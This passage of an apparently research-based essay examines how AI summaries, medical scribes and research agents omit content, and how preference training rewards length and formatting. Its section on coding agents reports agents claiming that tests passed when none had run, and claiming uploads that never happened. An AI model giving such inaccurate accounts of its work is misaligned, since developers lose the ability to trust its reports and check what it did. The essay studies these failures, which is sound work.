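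Readers had a much larger calibration error than the models, mainly because of overconfidence in the case of the multiple-choice questions. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. The figure for readers was 59% to 60%, and guessing would give 50%. The models' probabilities therefore contained a good deal of information about likely errors that never reached readers. This is one form of suppressed uncertainty, which is doubt that exists behind a text but doesn't appear in it.

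Part of the overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many for which the models' confidence was low, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were right. A reader who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would look overconfident on such a set.

In a second round, Steyvers and colleagues changed the explanations. Each answer was worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure, with a long explanation, a short one or none. Long explanations from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words and short ones had 34. Readers were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long ones. But the extra words did not help them separate right answers from wrong ones. Their success at this was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference the researchers attributed to chance.

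Length is part of polish, so this is the most direct evidence among these studies that polish raises trust without improving judgement. One weakness is that longer explanations usually contain more reasons, and readers may have been responding to those. If so, they were weighing the content, though not very successfully.

Plain statements of doubt affected readers, whose confidence rose as the wording went from "I am not sure" to "I am somewhat sure" to "I am sure". The researchers then reanalyzed the same data, keeping only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's own confidence. In those cases, readers' confidence was better calibrated, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

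Wording that matched the model's confidence helped participants know when to doubt it, but did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Most participants lacked expertise in the subjects. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39% of the same cases. For readers like these, a warning is useful mainly if they can postpone the decision or ask someone who knows more, and the hospital board can do both.

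### A source to compare with

Unlike an answer to a puzzle or trivia question, which is either right or wrong, a translation can also omit content, and the original text shows what is missing. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, told 306 participants, nearly all with English as their first language, that a system called TransLingo would translate an English text into Chinese and back again. The researchers had actually prepared the results beforehand, in readable and faithful versions. The readable version was a ChatGPT-4 paraphrase that prioritized ease of reading. For the faithful version, a researcher revised that paraphrase to restore content it had simplified or dropped.

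Participants read either two simple stories or two passages from a nineteenth-century translation of the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius. They saw the original and the result side by side and rated the translation's quality from 1 to 7, "compared to the original". The researchers estimated how much of the original had survived by calculating word overlap, the number of distinct content words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either.

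| Original | Version | Word overlap with the original | Average quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple stories | Readable | 0.38 | 5.27 |
| Simple stories | Faithful | 0.71 | 5.85 |
| *Meditations* | Readable | 0.14 | 5.21 |
| *Meditations* | Faithful | 0.45 | 5.23 |

The readable versions did not score higher in either case, as they should have if ease of reading governed judgement. With the simple stories, participants could follow the original and gave credit for keeping more of it. They rated the faithful version more than half a point higher and placed more trust in the system that had supposedly produced it. This is good evidence against the idea that people always prefer smooth text.

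Participants did not give the faithful version of the *Meditations* that credit. They rated the two versions nearly the same, although the faithful one again led by roughly 0.3 in word overlap. The readable version had an overlap of only 0.14, but participants still rated it "good" on average, about as high as the readable version of the stories. Some of that low overlap is harmless, because replacing an archaic word with a modern one lowers the figure without losing any meaning. Measures that allow for synonyms also favoured the faithful version, though by smaller margins.

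The study cannot show whether participants missed what the paraphrase had lost or noticed and didn't mind, because they gave only one overall rating. Someone struggling with sentences that averaged 72 words might have noticed the cuts and been grateful for them. Mao and colleagues conclude more cautiously that having the source in view does not mean being able to judge a text against it. They call this difference an evaluability gap.

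Another weakness of the comparison is that participants were not randomly assigned to the readable or the faithful version. The researchers tested the two at separate times between August 2023 and February 2025, while the public was rapidly becoming familiar with chatbots. Each level of difficulty included only two texts, and the stories differ from the *Meditations* in age, subject and length as well as difficulty. The statistical evidence that difficulty changed the effect is modest (p = 0.034).

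Even so, the result matters for anyone who reads an AI summary of something technical. Unlike the hospital board, these participants had a complete record of what the text should contain, yet with the harder material their ratings did not reflect what was missing. Even with the triage study open beside the memo, a board member who could not follow the study's statistics might do no better.

### Feeling less informed

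The most important counter-evidence is that people who read AI summaries felt they had learned less. In *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, Melumad and Yun (2025) ran seven experiments, with 10,462 participants in total, in which people learned about a topic from either an AI summary or ordinary web links and then wrote advice on it. Those who used AI reported shallower knowledge, even when the core facts were the same and even when the summary came with live links. They also felt less invested in their advice, which was sparser and less original, and other people were less likely to adopt it.

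These participants felt less well informed by a neat summary than by a page of links. Melumad (2025), *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, describes the appeal of asking a question and getting a polished synthesis as a feeling of "effortless learning". Evidently people can enjoy that ease and still sense that they have not learned much. This is hard to reconcile with any simple account in which easy reading makes people feel they know enough.

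The summary probably felt shallower than the links because people had done less work, not because they had noticed anything missing. If the facts were the same in both conditions, the summary left out nothing that the links contained. Yun told his university, NMSU, that traditional search makes people pose queries, compare sources and synthesise, whereas AI systems "pre-package" the information. A reader who judges her knowledge by her own effort would feel underinformed whether or not the summary was complete. That feeling might make her more careful in general, but it would not help her identify the missing point about children.

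She could also believe that her knowledge is shallow but sufficient for the decision, as most people would when buying a kettle. Melumad and Yun found an effect on how deep people said their knowledge was, which is a different measure from whether they thought it was sufficient.

Their results on advice point to another way content can go missing. Suppose a manager reads an AI memo that leaves nothing out, then briefs the board from memory. If she resembles the participants, her briefing will still be thinner than if she had done the research herself. People who received such advice were at least less inclined to follow it, perhaps because they could tell it was thin or because they trusted shorter advice less, as readers did with shorter explanations in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues.

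### Correct or complete?

Some AI users have described the completeness illusion. In a public-health study, *A Risk Taxonomy and Reflection Tool for Large Language Model Adoption*, participants worried that the list-like format of many AI answers makes them seem comprehensive and ranked by importance, which could give people a false sense of competence. These are opinions about how other readers might be affected, and the passage describing them reports no test.

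The studies mostly measured whether people trust an answer to be correct, which is different from whether they judge it complete. A board member might accept all thirty statements in the triage memo and still ask about children, because she has bought hospital software before. Another member might doubt the 88% figure but never wonder whether the memo left out a subject.

| Study | What the researchers recorded | What it bears on |
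|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave | Whether people adopted the AI's answer, whether they were right, and how confident they felt | Correctness |
| Steyvers and colleagues | The probability that readers gave to an answer being right | Correctness |
| Anthropic | Whether users checked facts, questioned reasoning or identified missing context during the chat | Checking for errors and for gaps, but not what users believed |
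| Mao and colleagues | One rating of overall quality against the original text | Readability and retained content together |
| Melumad and Yun | How deep people felt their knowledge was, and the advice they wrote | The reader's own learning |

None of these studies measured whether readers thought an answer contained everything they needed. Gehlbach and colleagues asked a similar question about their article on the school's water supply, but they varied only how many of the arguments people saw, not how polished the writing was. To test the illusion directly, researchers could vary both. They could give each reader one of four versions of the triage memo, with seven or all ten required points, in polished or rough prose, and ask whether it was sufficient for a decision and what, if anything, the reader still wanted to know. If polish creates the illusion, readers should rate the polished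 seven-point memo as closer to sufficient than the rough one and ask fewer questions about the three missing points.

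## What do AI summaries leave out, and why does the text stay smooth?

The way a model writes usually leaves no sign that a point is missing, so readers catch fewer omissions than they otherwise would.

### How a fact disappears without a trace

Let x be the source material and y the summary. A model gives every possible summary a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

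p(y | x) = ∏ p(y_t | y_<t, x)

Here y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t is everything the model has written before it. Each new token therefore depends on the source and the text so far.

Suppose a source on the triage tool contains three sentences:

1. In a study at two hospitals, the tool's urgency level matched that of senior clinicians for 88% of patients.
2. It rated 3% of the seriously ill as non-urgent.
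3. In a later pilot, average waiting times fell.

The model has reproduced the first sentence as far as "88% of patients". Suppose it then gives a probability of 50% to "but", 30% to "and" and 20% to a full stop. After "but", the 3% will probably come next, because no other fact in the source contrasts with the 88%. After "and", more good news fits better, so the summary may continue "and average waiting times fell in a later pilot".

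The result is true and reads well. An editor who cut sentence 2 from a finished text might leave behind a stray "however" or "this risk" that hints at the cut. The model chooses its connecting words as it writes, to fit the facts it includes, so it joins the first and third sentences with "and" and leaves no sign of the omission.

The source remains available at every later step, so the model could return to the 3%. But it may stop first, since the stop marker is one of the tokens it can generate at each step. Suppose that after each of the seventh, eighth and ninth points of the triage memo, the model has a 60% chance of raising another point and a 40% chance of starting its closing paragraph. It will reach the tenth point in 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 22% of attempts. The other 78% omit that point but still end with a proper closing paragraph, because the procedure never requires the model to compare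 its draft with a list of what it has yet to mention.

The formula is the chain rule of probability, which could describe a careful doctor's writing just as well, so it does not prove that models must omit things. A model that gives enough probability to every required point will cover them all. Many current systems also write a plan before they answer, and the later tokens depend on that plan. The plan helps if it includes the point about children.

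For *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, researchers tried to remove every trace of a single fact from otherwise sound clinical notes. A panel of AI models judged 71 of 126 attempts (56%) successful. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or because the note no longer read naturally. The notes stated about a third of their facts in more than one place, which makes those facts harder to remove completely. A model writing from scratch probably leaves fewer traces of a missing fact than these edits did, because it can write the whole text to read naturally without it.

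### Which losses matter?

Every summary leaves something out. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation in dentistry and wider healthcare, points out that somebody has to judge what a clinical record can safely omit. A reasonable test is whether a competent reader would act differently if they knew the missing fact. By this standard, the triage memo can leave out the supplier's address but not the point about children.

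Auditors of clinical notes use a finer scale based on the same idea. A critical failure would plausibly change treatment or safety, a supporting one makes the record worse without changing what happens next, and a peripheral one has no plausible consequence. These grades are partly subjective. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, two leading models that graded the same details without written criteria agreed little more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). With a written rubric, kappa was 0.66, but that test also used a different pair of models and different items.

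Doctors leave things out too. The same researchers compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations, and every note had at least one material discrepancy. In the larger of the two collections, 56% of the discrepancies were missing facts. Some of these facts were probably sensible to cut, but a note written by a human isn't necessarily complete.

### What AI scribes lose

An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the note, which a clinician then checks and signs. Scribes are useful for studying omissions because the recording shows what the note could have contained.

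Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, had a researcher and a medical resident read out scripts based on real consultations while one of two commercial AI scribes took notes. The residents then found 127 errors in 44 draft notes. Of these, 88 were omissions, an average of two omissions per note.

An older test by Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024), *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, shows that the facts the model records correctly can change from run to run. The researchers gave ChatGPT-4 the transcripts of 14 simulated consultations and had it write each note three times. Omissions made up 86.3% of the errors, and one was serious: a note on a patient with pneumonia left out the recommendation to admit them to hospital. On average, only 53% of the facts being checked were correct in all three versions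 of a note, while nearly 30% were correct in only one or two. The model had the same transcript each time, so it could have included these facts in every version. A doctor who sees only one version cannot tell which missing facts another run would have included.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran a much larger audit. They put the same 142 consultations, none involving real patients, through three commercial scribes. One product wrote two notes per consultation, bringing the total to 565 notes. An AI model searched these for errors and flagged 5,898 that it rated important enough to check. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each error, and a third settled disagreements.

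The 618 findings that remained were spread over 177 notes, or 31.3% of the notes (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). That percentage covers every kind of failure, including false statements. Omissions accounted for 143 of the findings and appeared in 15.4% of the notes.

A note can read smoothly despite an omission. In one case, a clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note included the resulting advice without the diagnosis. In another, the clinician asked about allergies and received an answer, but the note recorded a new prescription without any allergy status. The dropped diagnoses that Fox and colleagues grouped together all came from one product and occurred in both of its note templates, so the note format may have contributed more than the model's choice of words.

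The share of errors that are omissions varies widely between the audits. The figure for Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, comes from the review of earlier work by Fox and colleagues.

| Audit | Material | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Kernberg and colleagues | ChatGPT-4, 42 notes | 86.3% |
| Biro and colleagues | Two commercial scribes, 44 notes | 83% and 54% |
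| Anderson and colleagues | Five commercial scribes, 14 simulated consultations | 76.3% |
| Fox and colleagues | Three commercial scribes, 565 notes | 23.1% |

These percentages measure the share of errors that are omissions, so a hospital can't use them to work out how often a scribe omits something. If a scribe made only one error in a year and it was an omission, its percentage would be 100%. Counts per note are more informative, but they differ even more between studies. Biro and colleagues found 2.0 omissions per note, while Fox and colleagues found about 0.25 (143 ÷ 565), and some of their 143 findings describe the same omission twice.

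Much of this gap probably comes from how the auditors counted. Fox and colleagues told their models to reject a suspected error if there was any defensible reason to. Under that rule, the models kept 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. A model can check a fabrication against the transcript, but to confirm an omission it must also judge that the fact belonged in the note. The researchers looked at 40 rejected omissions and found that the models had rejected ten because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

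The standard of review matters just as much for the headline figure. Fox and colleagues took 115 of the notes and asked one of the models to apply a more lenient rule, which kept any finding a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with at least one failure rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Two clinicians who checked samples of the results upheld 32 of 33 confirmed findings, but they also accepted all 13 rejected findings that the researchers had mixed in. Either the strict rule excluded many real errors or clinicians tend to agree with whatever someone flags.

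*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a study of ordinary practice, agrees most closely with the larger audit. Physicians assessed drafts of their own notes and reported accidental omissions in 18% of 356 notes, compared with 15.4% in the audit. A hospital could therefore reasonably expect an important omission in about one note in six, though a stricter or looser definition of "important" would change that number a great deal. Fox and colleagues had no human-written notes for the same consultations, so their audit cannot show whether AI scribes omit more than doctors do.

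A good overall rating does not rule out omissions. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products for primary care. Evaluators found deleted words or omissions in the output of all six but still rated every product's medical notes as good or excellent. Even one small omission counted, so the ratings may have been fair, but a buyer would learn very little from them about what was missing.

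*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that when Biro and colleagues planted errors in notes, physicians caught the omissions about as often as the factual errors. This counts against the group's earlier, plausible suggestion that omissions are the hardest errors for a clinician to catch because she has to remember what the patient told her, perhaps several patients ago.

### Gaps that exist before the model starts

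In the formula, x is whatever the model receives, which may be less than what happened in the room. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* simulated consultations in which an interpreter made mistakes. In nine cases, the interpreter left out something a speaker had said. One scribe's note had the same omission in six of these cases, and the other's in seven. The numbers are tiny, but there is no obvious reason why a note based on an incomplete translation would look incomplete.

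Speech recognition can lose material in the same way. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of earlier studies, describes software that missed about one in five depression-related terms in psychiatric settings. Other systems often dropped short replies such as "don't know". The resulting transcripts "appeared detailed but contained critical gaps", so even a perfect summary of one would produce an incomplete note.

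Sometimes the model fills the gap instead. In one consultation examined by Fox and colleagues, the patient's name was inaudible, and the note gave the patient's name as "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. Two of the three scribes also described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. In one of these calls, the clinician had said that an examination was impossible, but the note described the patient's rash under the heading for physical examination.

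These are commission errors, but each also hides an omission, because the note does not state that the name was inaudible or that nobody had examined the patient. Based on the formula, a model may invent findings here partly because the heading "Physical examination" is in the text so far and findings normally follow it. Fox and colleagues did not count how often the scribes correctly marked something as unknown, so their examples do not give a rate. Excluding invented identities and dates, which access to the patient's record might have prevented, would lower their headline figure from 31.3% to 24.8%.

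Research agents are AI systems that search for sources and then write a report, so omissions can begin at the search stage. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) classifies the errors found in such systems' step-by-step records. One is "premature stopping", in which an agent answers before it has collected all the necessary evidence. Another is relying on search-result previews without opening the pages. An agent may also report only one side of a disagreement between sources, or use its general knowledge to fill a required part of the report that the sources don't cover. A reader who sees only the finished report would struggle to detect any of these errors.

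### Research findings without their limits

Summaries of research often leave out the words that limit a conclusion. One abstract reported that the drug dulaglutide, taken once a week at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on body-mass index. A summary by the model LLaMA 3.3 70B called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood-sugar control in this group. It omitted the doses, the comparison with a placebo, the 26 weeks and the result for body-mass index, and it claimed more than the trial showed.

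The example comes from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, the study behind the warning about exaggerated findings in Times Higher Education. They collected 4,900 summaries from 10 models, 4,300 of them based on abstracts and 600 on full medical articles. They classed a conclusion as broad if it had at least one of three features:

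- It was about a whole category without saying how many, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- It was in the present tense, which extends a result beyond the people in the study.
- It recommended an action.

They then compared how often the summaries and the originals drew broad conclusions. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 did. The table shows the figures for summaries of those abstracts, first with a plain request and then with one telling the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

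| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely for every model here except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over the whole study, it multiplied the odds of a broad conclusion by 1.90 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one, but they did not test this. Alternatively, the models may have treated "accurate" as meaning free of false statements, and a summary can meet that standard while omitting some qualifications.

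Reducing randomness worked better. A model's temperature setting controls how often it selects something other than its most probable token. At a temperature of 0, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. Most people who use a chatbot's website cannot change this setting.

Peters and Chin-Yee also examined summaries of the 100 full articles that experts had written for the newsletter NEJM Journal Watch. Their conclusions were not reliably broader or narrower than those of the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the human ones. The difference is smaller when measured as a share of summaries. If 30% of the human summaries had a broad conclusion, 68% of the models' summaries would, a little over twice the share. The comparison is demanding, because experts who write for other doctors are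 probably more careful than a university press office would be.

Claude models performed best, and Peters and Chin-Yee recommend them for summarising research because their summaries did not differ significantly from the originals, but the evidence for the newest Claude model tested is weaker than this suggests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave 40 broad conclusions in 100 summaries and ChatGPT-4.5 gave 41, against 20 in the abstracts. The result was just statistically significant for ChatGPT-4.5 (p = 0.047) and just short of significant for Claude 3.7 (p = 0.064). These results are too close to justify treating one model as faithful and the other as biased.

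A more basic objection is that the method relies on grammar. Many people summarise research in the present tense without meaning to extend its conclusions, and other studies may justify a broad statement. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were warranted. They argue that someone who asks for a summary of a text wants to know what that text concluded. This is fair, but the percentages measure how often the wording changed, and only some of the changes would mislead a doctor, probably including those in the dulaglutide summary.

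The models in the study date from March 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better or worse. Newer evidence is indirect. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that language models rated scientific conclusions, including broad unquantified ones, more highly than laypeople or experts did. A model that rates broad claims highly might also be more likely to write them, but the paper tested ratings, not summaries. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), five recent models wrote abstracts of that paper itself, and the researchers found errors by checking each claim against the full text. This method would catch "safe" in the dulaglutide summary but not the missing result for body-mass index, because it checks only claims that the summary makes.

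### Agents' reports on their own work

A coding agent is an AI system that does programming tasks by reading files, changing them and running commands. When it finishes, it writes the developer a short report. The software that runs the agent logs every action, so researchers can compare the report with a complete record.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, did this for 5,115 sessions by real developers. They used a language model to extract the claims from each report, then matched each claim to at most one action in the log. Their measure of omission is the share of actions left without a match:

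omission = 1 − (actions matched by a claim ÷ all actions in the log)

The average was 0.906, so a report mentioned about one action in eleven. Most of this follows from length. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. Since each claim can match only one action, the score for such a session cannot fall below 1 − 4/59 ≈ 0.93, even if the four-claim report is excellent. For example, "I updated the date format in all twelve files" would count as one action out of twelve. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that a report has to be shorter than the log, but they argue that what matters is how much shorter it is and what it leaves out.

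They therefore added a second measure, "recoverability", meaning how well someone could reconstruct the log from the report alone. A model read only the report and listed the types of action it implied, such as reading, writing or running a command. The researchers compared this list with the log using F1, a score that combines the share of listed actions that are correct with the share of real actions that the list includes. If the list has four actions, all correct, and the log has 59, then

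F1 = 2 × 4 ÷ (4 + 59) ≈ 0.13.

The average F1 score was 0.202. F1 doesn't measure the percentage of actions recovered, though Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe this result as recovering about a fifth of the agent's actions. In the example, the list includes only 7% of the actions but scores 0.13. The example also shows that recoverability has the same problem as the first measure. A short report produces a short list, which scores low however well the agent chose what to mention.

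Neither number distinguishes routine actions from important ones. A developer rarely needs to know about every file an agent opened, but she does need to know whether it ran the tests. The individual cases are more worrying because they involve important actions. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched through the test files and never run them, and a developer reading that report would have no hint that a step was missing. Another claimed to have uploaded its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log contained no such command. When the researchers checked 99 claims by hand, they found support in the log for only 36. They chose those claims to cover different kinds of verdict from an AI judge, so the result is not an estimate of how often agents make unsupported claims.

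Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether reports drift back towards the agent's original plan. They compared the order of actions implied by the report with the order in the plan and in the log. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log. This may be because the plan is often still in the text the model draws on when it writes the report.

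Part of this pattern is built into the measure, however. If the log contains every planned step in the planned order, any sequence the report shares with the plan must also appear in the log. The report therefore cannot score as closer to the plan than to the log. That becomes possible only when the agent departs from the plan, so some increase is to be expected. The sessions with the greatest departures are better evidence, because their reports typically did resemble the abandoned plan more than the work. The researchers cannot say whether this comes from training towards coherent stories, the plan's influence on the wording or something else.

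An unusually thin report was a very weak warning sign. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed code the agent had written, the omission score was only 1.6 percentage points higher.

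## Does training reward polish over coverage?

Developers can train a model to leave out less only if covering more raises the score they train it on. Much of that score comes from people who pick the better of two answers, usually without a list of required points. Large collections of these votes show what people reward.

### How votes become a rating

On a typical voting site, a visitor asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The usual way to turn these votes into ratings is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each language model a strength, θ, and assumes that only the difference in strength matters:

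P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A difference in strength of 0 gives A a 50% chance of winning, a difference of 1 gives it 73%, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. The difference is the log-odds of A winning, which is the natural logarithm of its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable.

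In this form, anything that wins votes counts as strength, including length. Style control adds a term to separate the two:

P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + β·Δstyle)

Δstyle is a measured difference between the two answers, such as how much longer answer A is, and β is how much voters value that difference. Researchers can estimate β because the same model writes the longer answer in some comparisons and the shorter one in others.

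Suppose two models are equally good, so θ_A − θ_B = 0, and the longer answer still wins 72% of the votes. Then

β·Δstyle = ln(0.72 ÷ 0.28) ≈ 0.94.

Leaderboards often use a scale on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten. On that scale, 0.94 is worth about 164 points. If the leaderboard didn't adjust for length, a model would appear to lead an equally good model by that much just by always writing more.

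### Votes from October 2026

In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each turned the same pretrained model into an assistant. Visitors to a website, some of them at a conference on language models, compared the assistants' answers without knowing which model had written which. The longer answer won 72% of the 999 decisive votes between answers of different lengths. It won 57% of the time when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when more than 6.7 times as long.

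The 72% is the same as in the worked example, but the models here were not equally good, so length cannot fully explain it. Huang and colleagues estimated the effects of four style features, then repeated the estimates with new votes after the agents had retrained their models. The table shows the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation advantage in each feature if the models were equally strong.

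| Feature | First round, log-odds | Chance of winning | Second round, log-odds | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.17 | 54% | 0.39 | 60% |
| List items | 0.29 | 57% | 0.22 | 56% |
| Bold text | 0.22 | 56% | −0.01 | 50% |
| Headings | −0.01 | 50% | 0.12 | 53% |

In the first round, the estimate for length was not reliably different from zero (95% interval −0.04 to 0.37). Longer answers tended to come from stronger models and contain more lists, and the calculation attributed much of their advantage to those factors. In the second round, length had a clear effect. Lists helped in both rounds, although putting content in a list adds no facts.

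Adjusting for style reduced the rating gap between the best and worst of the ten agents' models from 365 points to 208, so style accounts for, or at least correlates with, about two-fifths of the gap. But models that wrote longer answers still had higher ratings. The correlation between a model's median answer length and its rating was 0.78 without style control and 0.72 with it. Both correlations exceed the roughly 0.65 needed to rule out chance with ten models, but they are uncertain because the sample is so small.

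A correlation of 0.72 after adjustment could mean that the adjustment was too weak or that the models with short answers really were worse. For the lowest-rated model, 21% of answers were under 150 characters, which is too short for most requests for advice or analysis.

Style control reduces the excess credit that unadjusted ratings give to padding, but it may also give too little credit for coverage. If the ten-point triage memo beats the seven-point one because it is longer, the adjustment removes some of the credit for the longer memo's extra coverage.

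### What people say they want

A larger set of ratings shows a similar preference for length. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed data collected in late 2023 from 1,396 people in 35 countries. Participants first rated how much they cared about seven qualities, such as safety and creativity. Helpfulness and factuality scored highest, at about 90 and 89 out of 100. Participants then rated 29,347 answers from 1 to 100, with up to four models answering each prompt.

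Of the 12 features measured, length was the most strongly linked to ratings, although the survey had not asked about it. The table shows some of the estimates, which compare answers to the same prompt and adjust for the other features and the model that wrote each answer.

| Feature of the answer | Rating points per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Similarity to the prompt | +3.69 |
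| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Caution and caveat phrases | +0.05 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | −2.14 |

An extra 5.56 points is not much, given that the highest and lowest ratings in a typical conversation were 52 points apart. The result for caution is more relevant to caveats. Answers with more cautionary phrases scored no better or worse than others, even though participants rated the importance of safety at 80 out of 100. However, the measure counts set phrases, so it cannot distinguish a necessary warning from a routine one.

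In a study by Chen and colleagues, whether people rewarded the qualities they said they valued depended on how the researchers measured those qualities. When the researchers counted features of the text, people who cared more about a quality did not reward it more. When they used other participants' opinions of which models had that quality, people did reward what they had said they valued. Participants also perceived longer answers as slightly more factual, so they may have been rewarding factuality as they saw it, with length as one of the clues.

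### Bias, or a taste for fuller answers?

A preference for longer answers may be sound, because covering ten points takes more words than covering seven. Huang and colleagues interpret the votes in their study this way, saying that people preferred complete and detailed answers, but they report no check of the answers against a list of required points. People's written comments in the older data give this interpretation some support. Chen and colleagues found that 24% of participants asked for a longer or more detailed answer at least once, while only 7% asked for a shorter one. Their search missed most such requests, so both shares are probably too low. The answers in that study were also short, with a median of 57 words, and a preference for more detail is easier to justify at that length than at 1,000 words.

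The case for bias is that people reward length and layout even when they gain nothing from them. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made readers more confident in an answer without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. In the data Chen and colleagues used, perceived factuality was almost unrelated to the number of figures and names per 100 words. This could mean that length impressed people more than content did, but a longer answer with the same density also contains more facts in total.

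More votes of the same kind won't settle this, because longer answers ordinarily contain more content too, so an experiment has to separate the two. One test is to pad the seven-point triage memo with sentences that add nothing and see whether people prefer it to the original. Another is to replace the point about children in the ten-point memo with padding of the same length and see whether people prefer the complete version. Voters who prefer fuller answers for their content would choose the unpadded memo in both tests. Voters who judge by length would choose the padded memo in the first test and have no preference in the second.

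Soumik (2026) tested five AI judges in this way in *Judging the Judges*. In 50 pairs, one answer was a rewrite of the other, meant to add elaboration but no new facts. The longer answers averaged 178 words and the shorter ones 64. In another 25 pairs, one answer was complete and the other was the same text cut to about 40% of its length. The preference score in the table is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. A judge indifferent to padding would score 0.

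| Judge | Preference for the longer answer when it adds no facts | Chose the complete answer over the cut one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

All five judges recognised the complete answer when the alternative was missing more than half of the text, but three of them also rewarded padding, so both explanations are partly right for those three. Asking the judges to reason step by step before choosing did not solve the problem, and GPT-4o's score rose from −0.04 to +0.26.

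The padding test has flaws. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the rewrite meant to be longer came out shorter than the original, and Soumik kept those pairs, counting whichever text was longer. Elaboration can also help a reader without adding a fact, for example by explaining a term. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may judge differently.

Formatting is easier to isolate because the same content can appear with or without it. Soumik showed 30 pairs of answers to two people, one of them himself. In each pair, one version used markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold type, and the other was plain prose. The two people chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five AI judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time, close to the human rate.

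This study is far too small to establish what people prefer. With 60 choices, the plausible range runs from about 44% to 70%, even if every choice was independent. The two annotators also agreed on only 53% of the pairs, barely more than chance. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the gap between their choices and those of an AI judge that picks markdown 97% of the time. That gap matters for training because developers also use AI judges to choose the answers a model should imitate.

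### How a preference becomes a habit

Preference training applies the voting formula to individual answers. The model that learns to predict raters' picks gives each answer a reward, r, such that

P(a rater picks A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B).

The developer then adjusts the assistant to earn higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. In a common version of this method, the ideal result is

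new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/λ),

where ∝ means "proportional to" and a smaller λ means a weaker penalty.

Suppose an assistant is equally likely to write a short or a long version of the triage memo. Both make the same seven points, but the long one earns 0.94 more reward. If λ is 1, training multiplies the odds of the long version by e^0.94 ≈ 2.6, and the assistant writes it 72% of the time. If λ is 0.25, the odds rise by a factor of about 44, and the assistant writes the long version 98% of the time, even though raters prefer length in only 72% of comparisons.

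If raters reliably preferred the memo that mentioned children, the same multiplication would soon make that point routine. But if they do not notice the difference, the point earns no extra reward, the factor is e^0 = 1, and training leaves its probability unchanged. The formula gives an ideal result that real training only approximates, and developers can correct the rewards for length.

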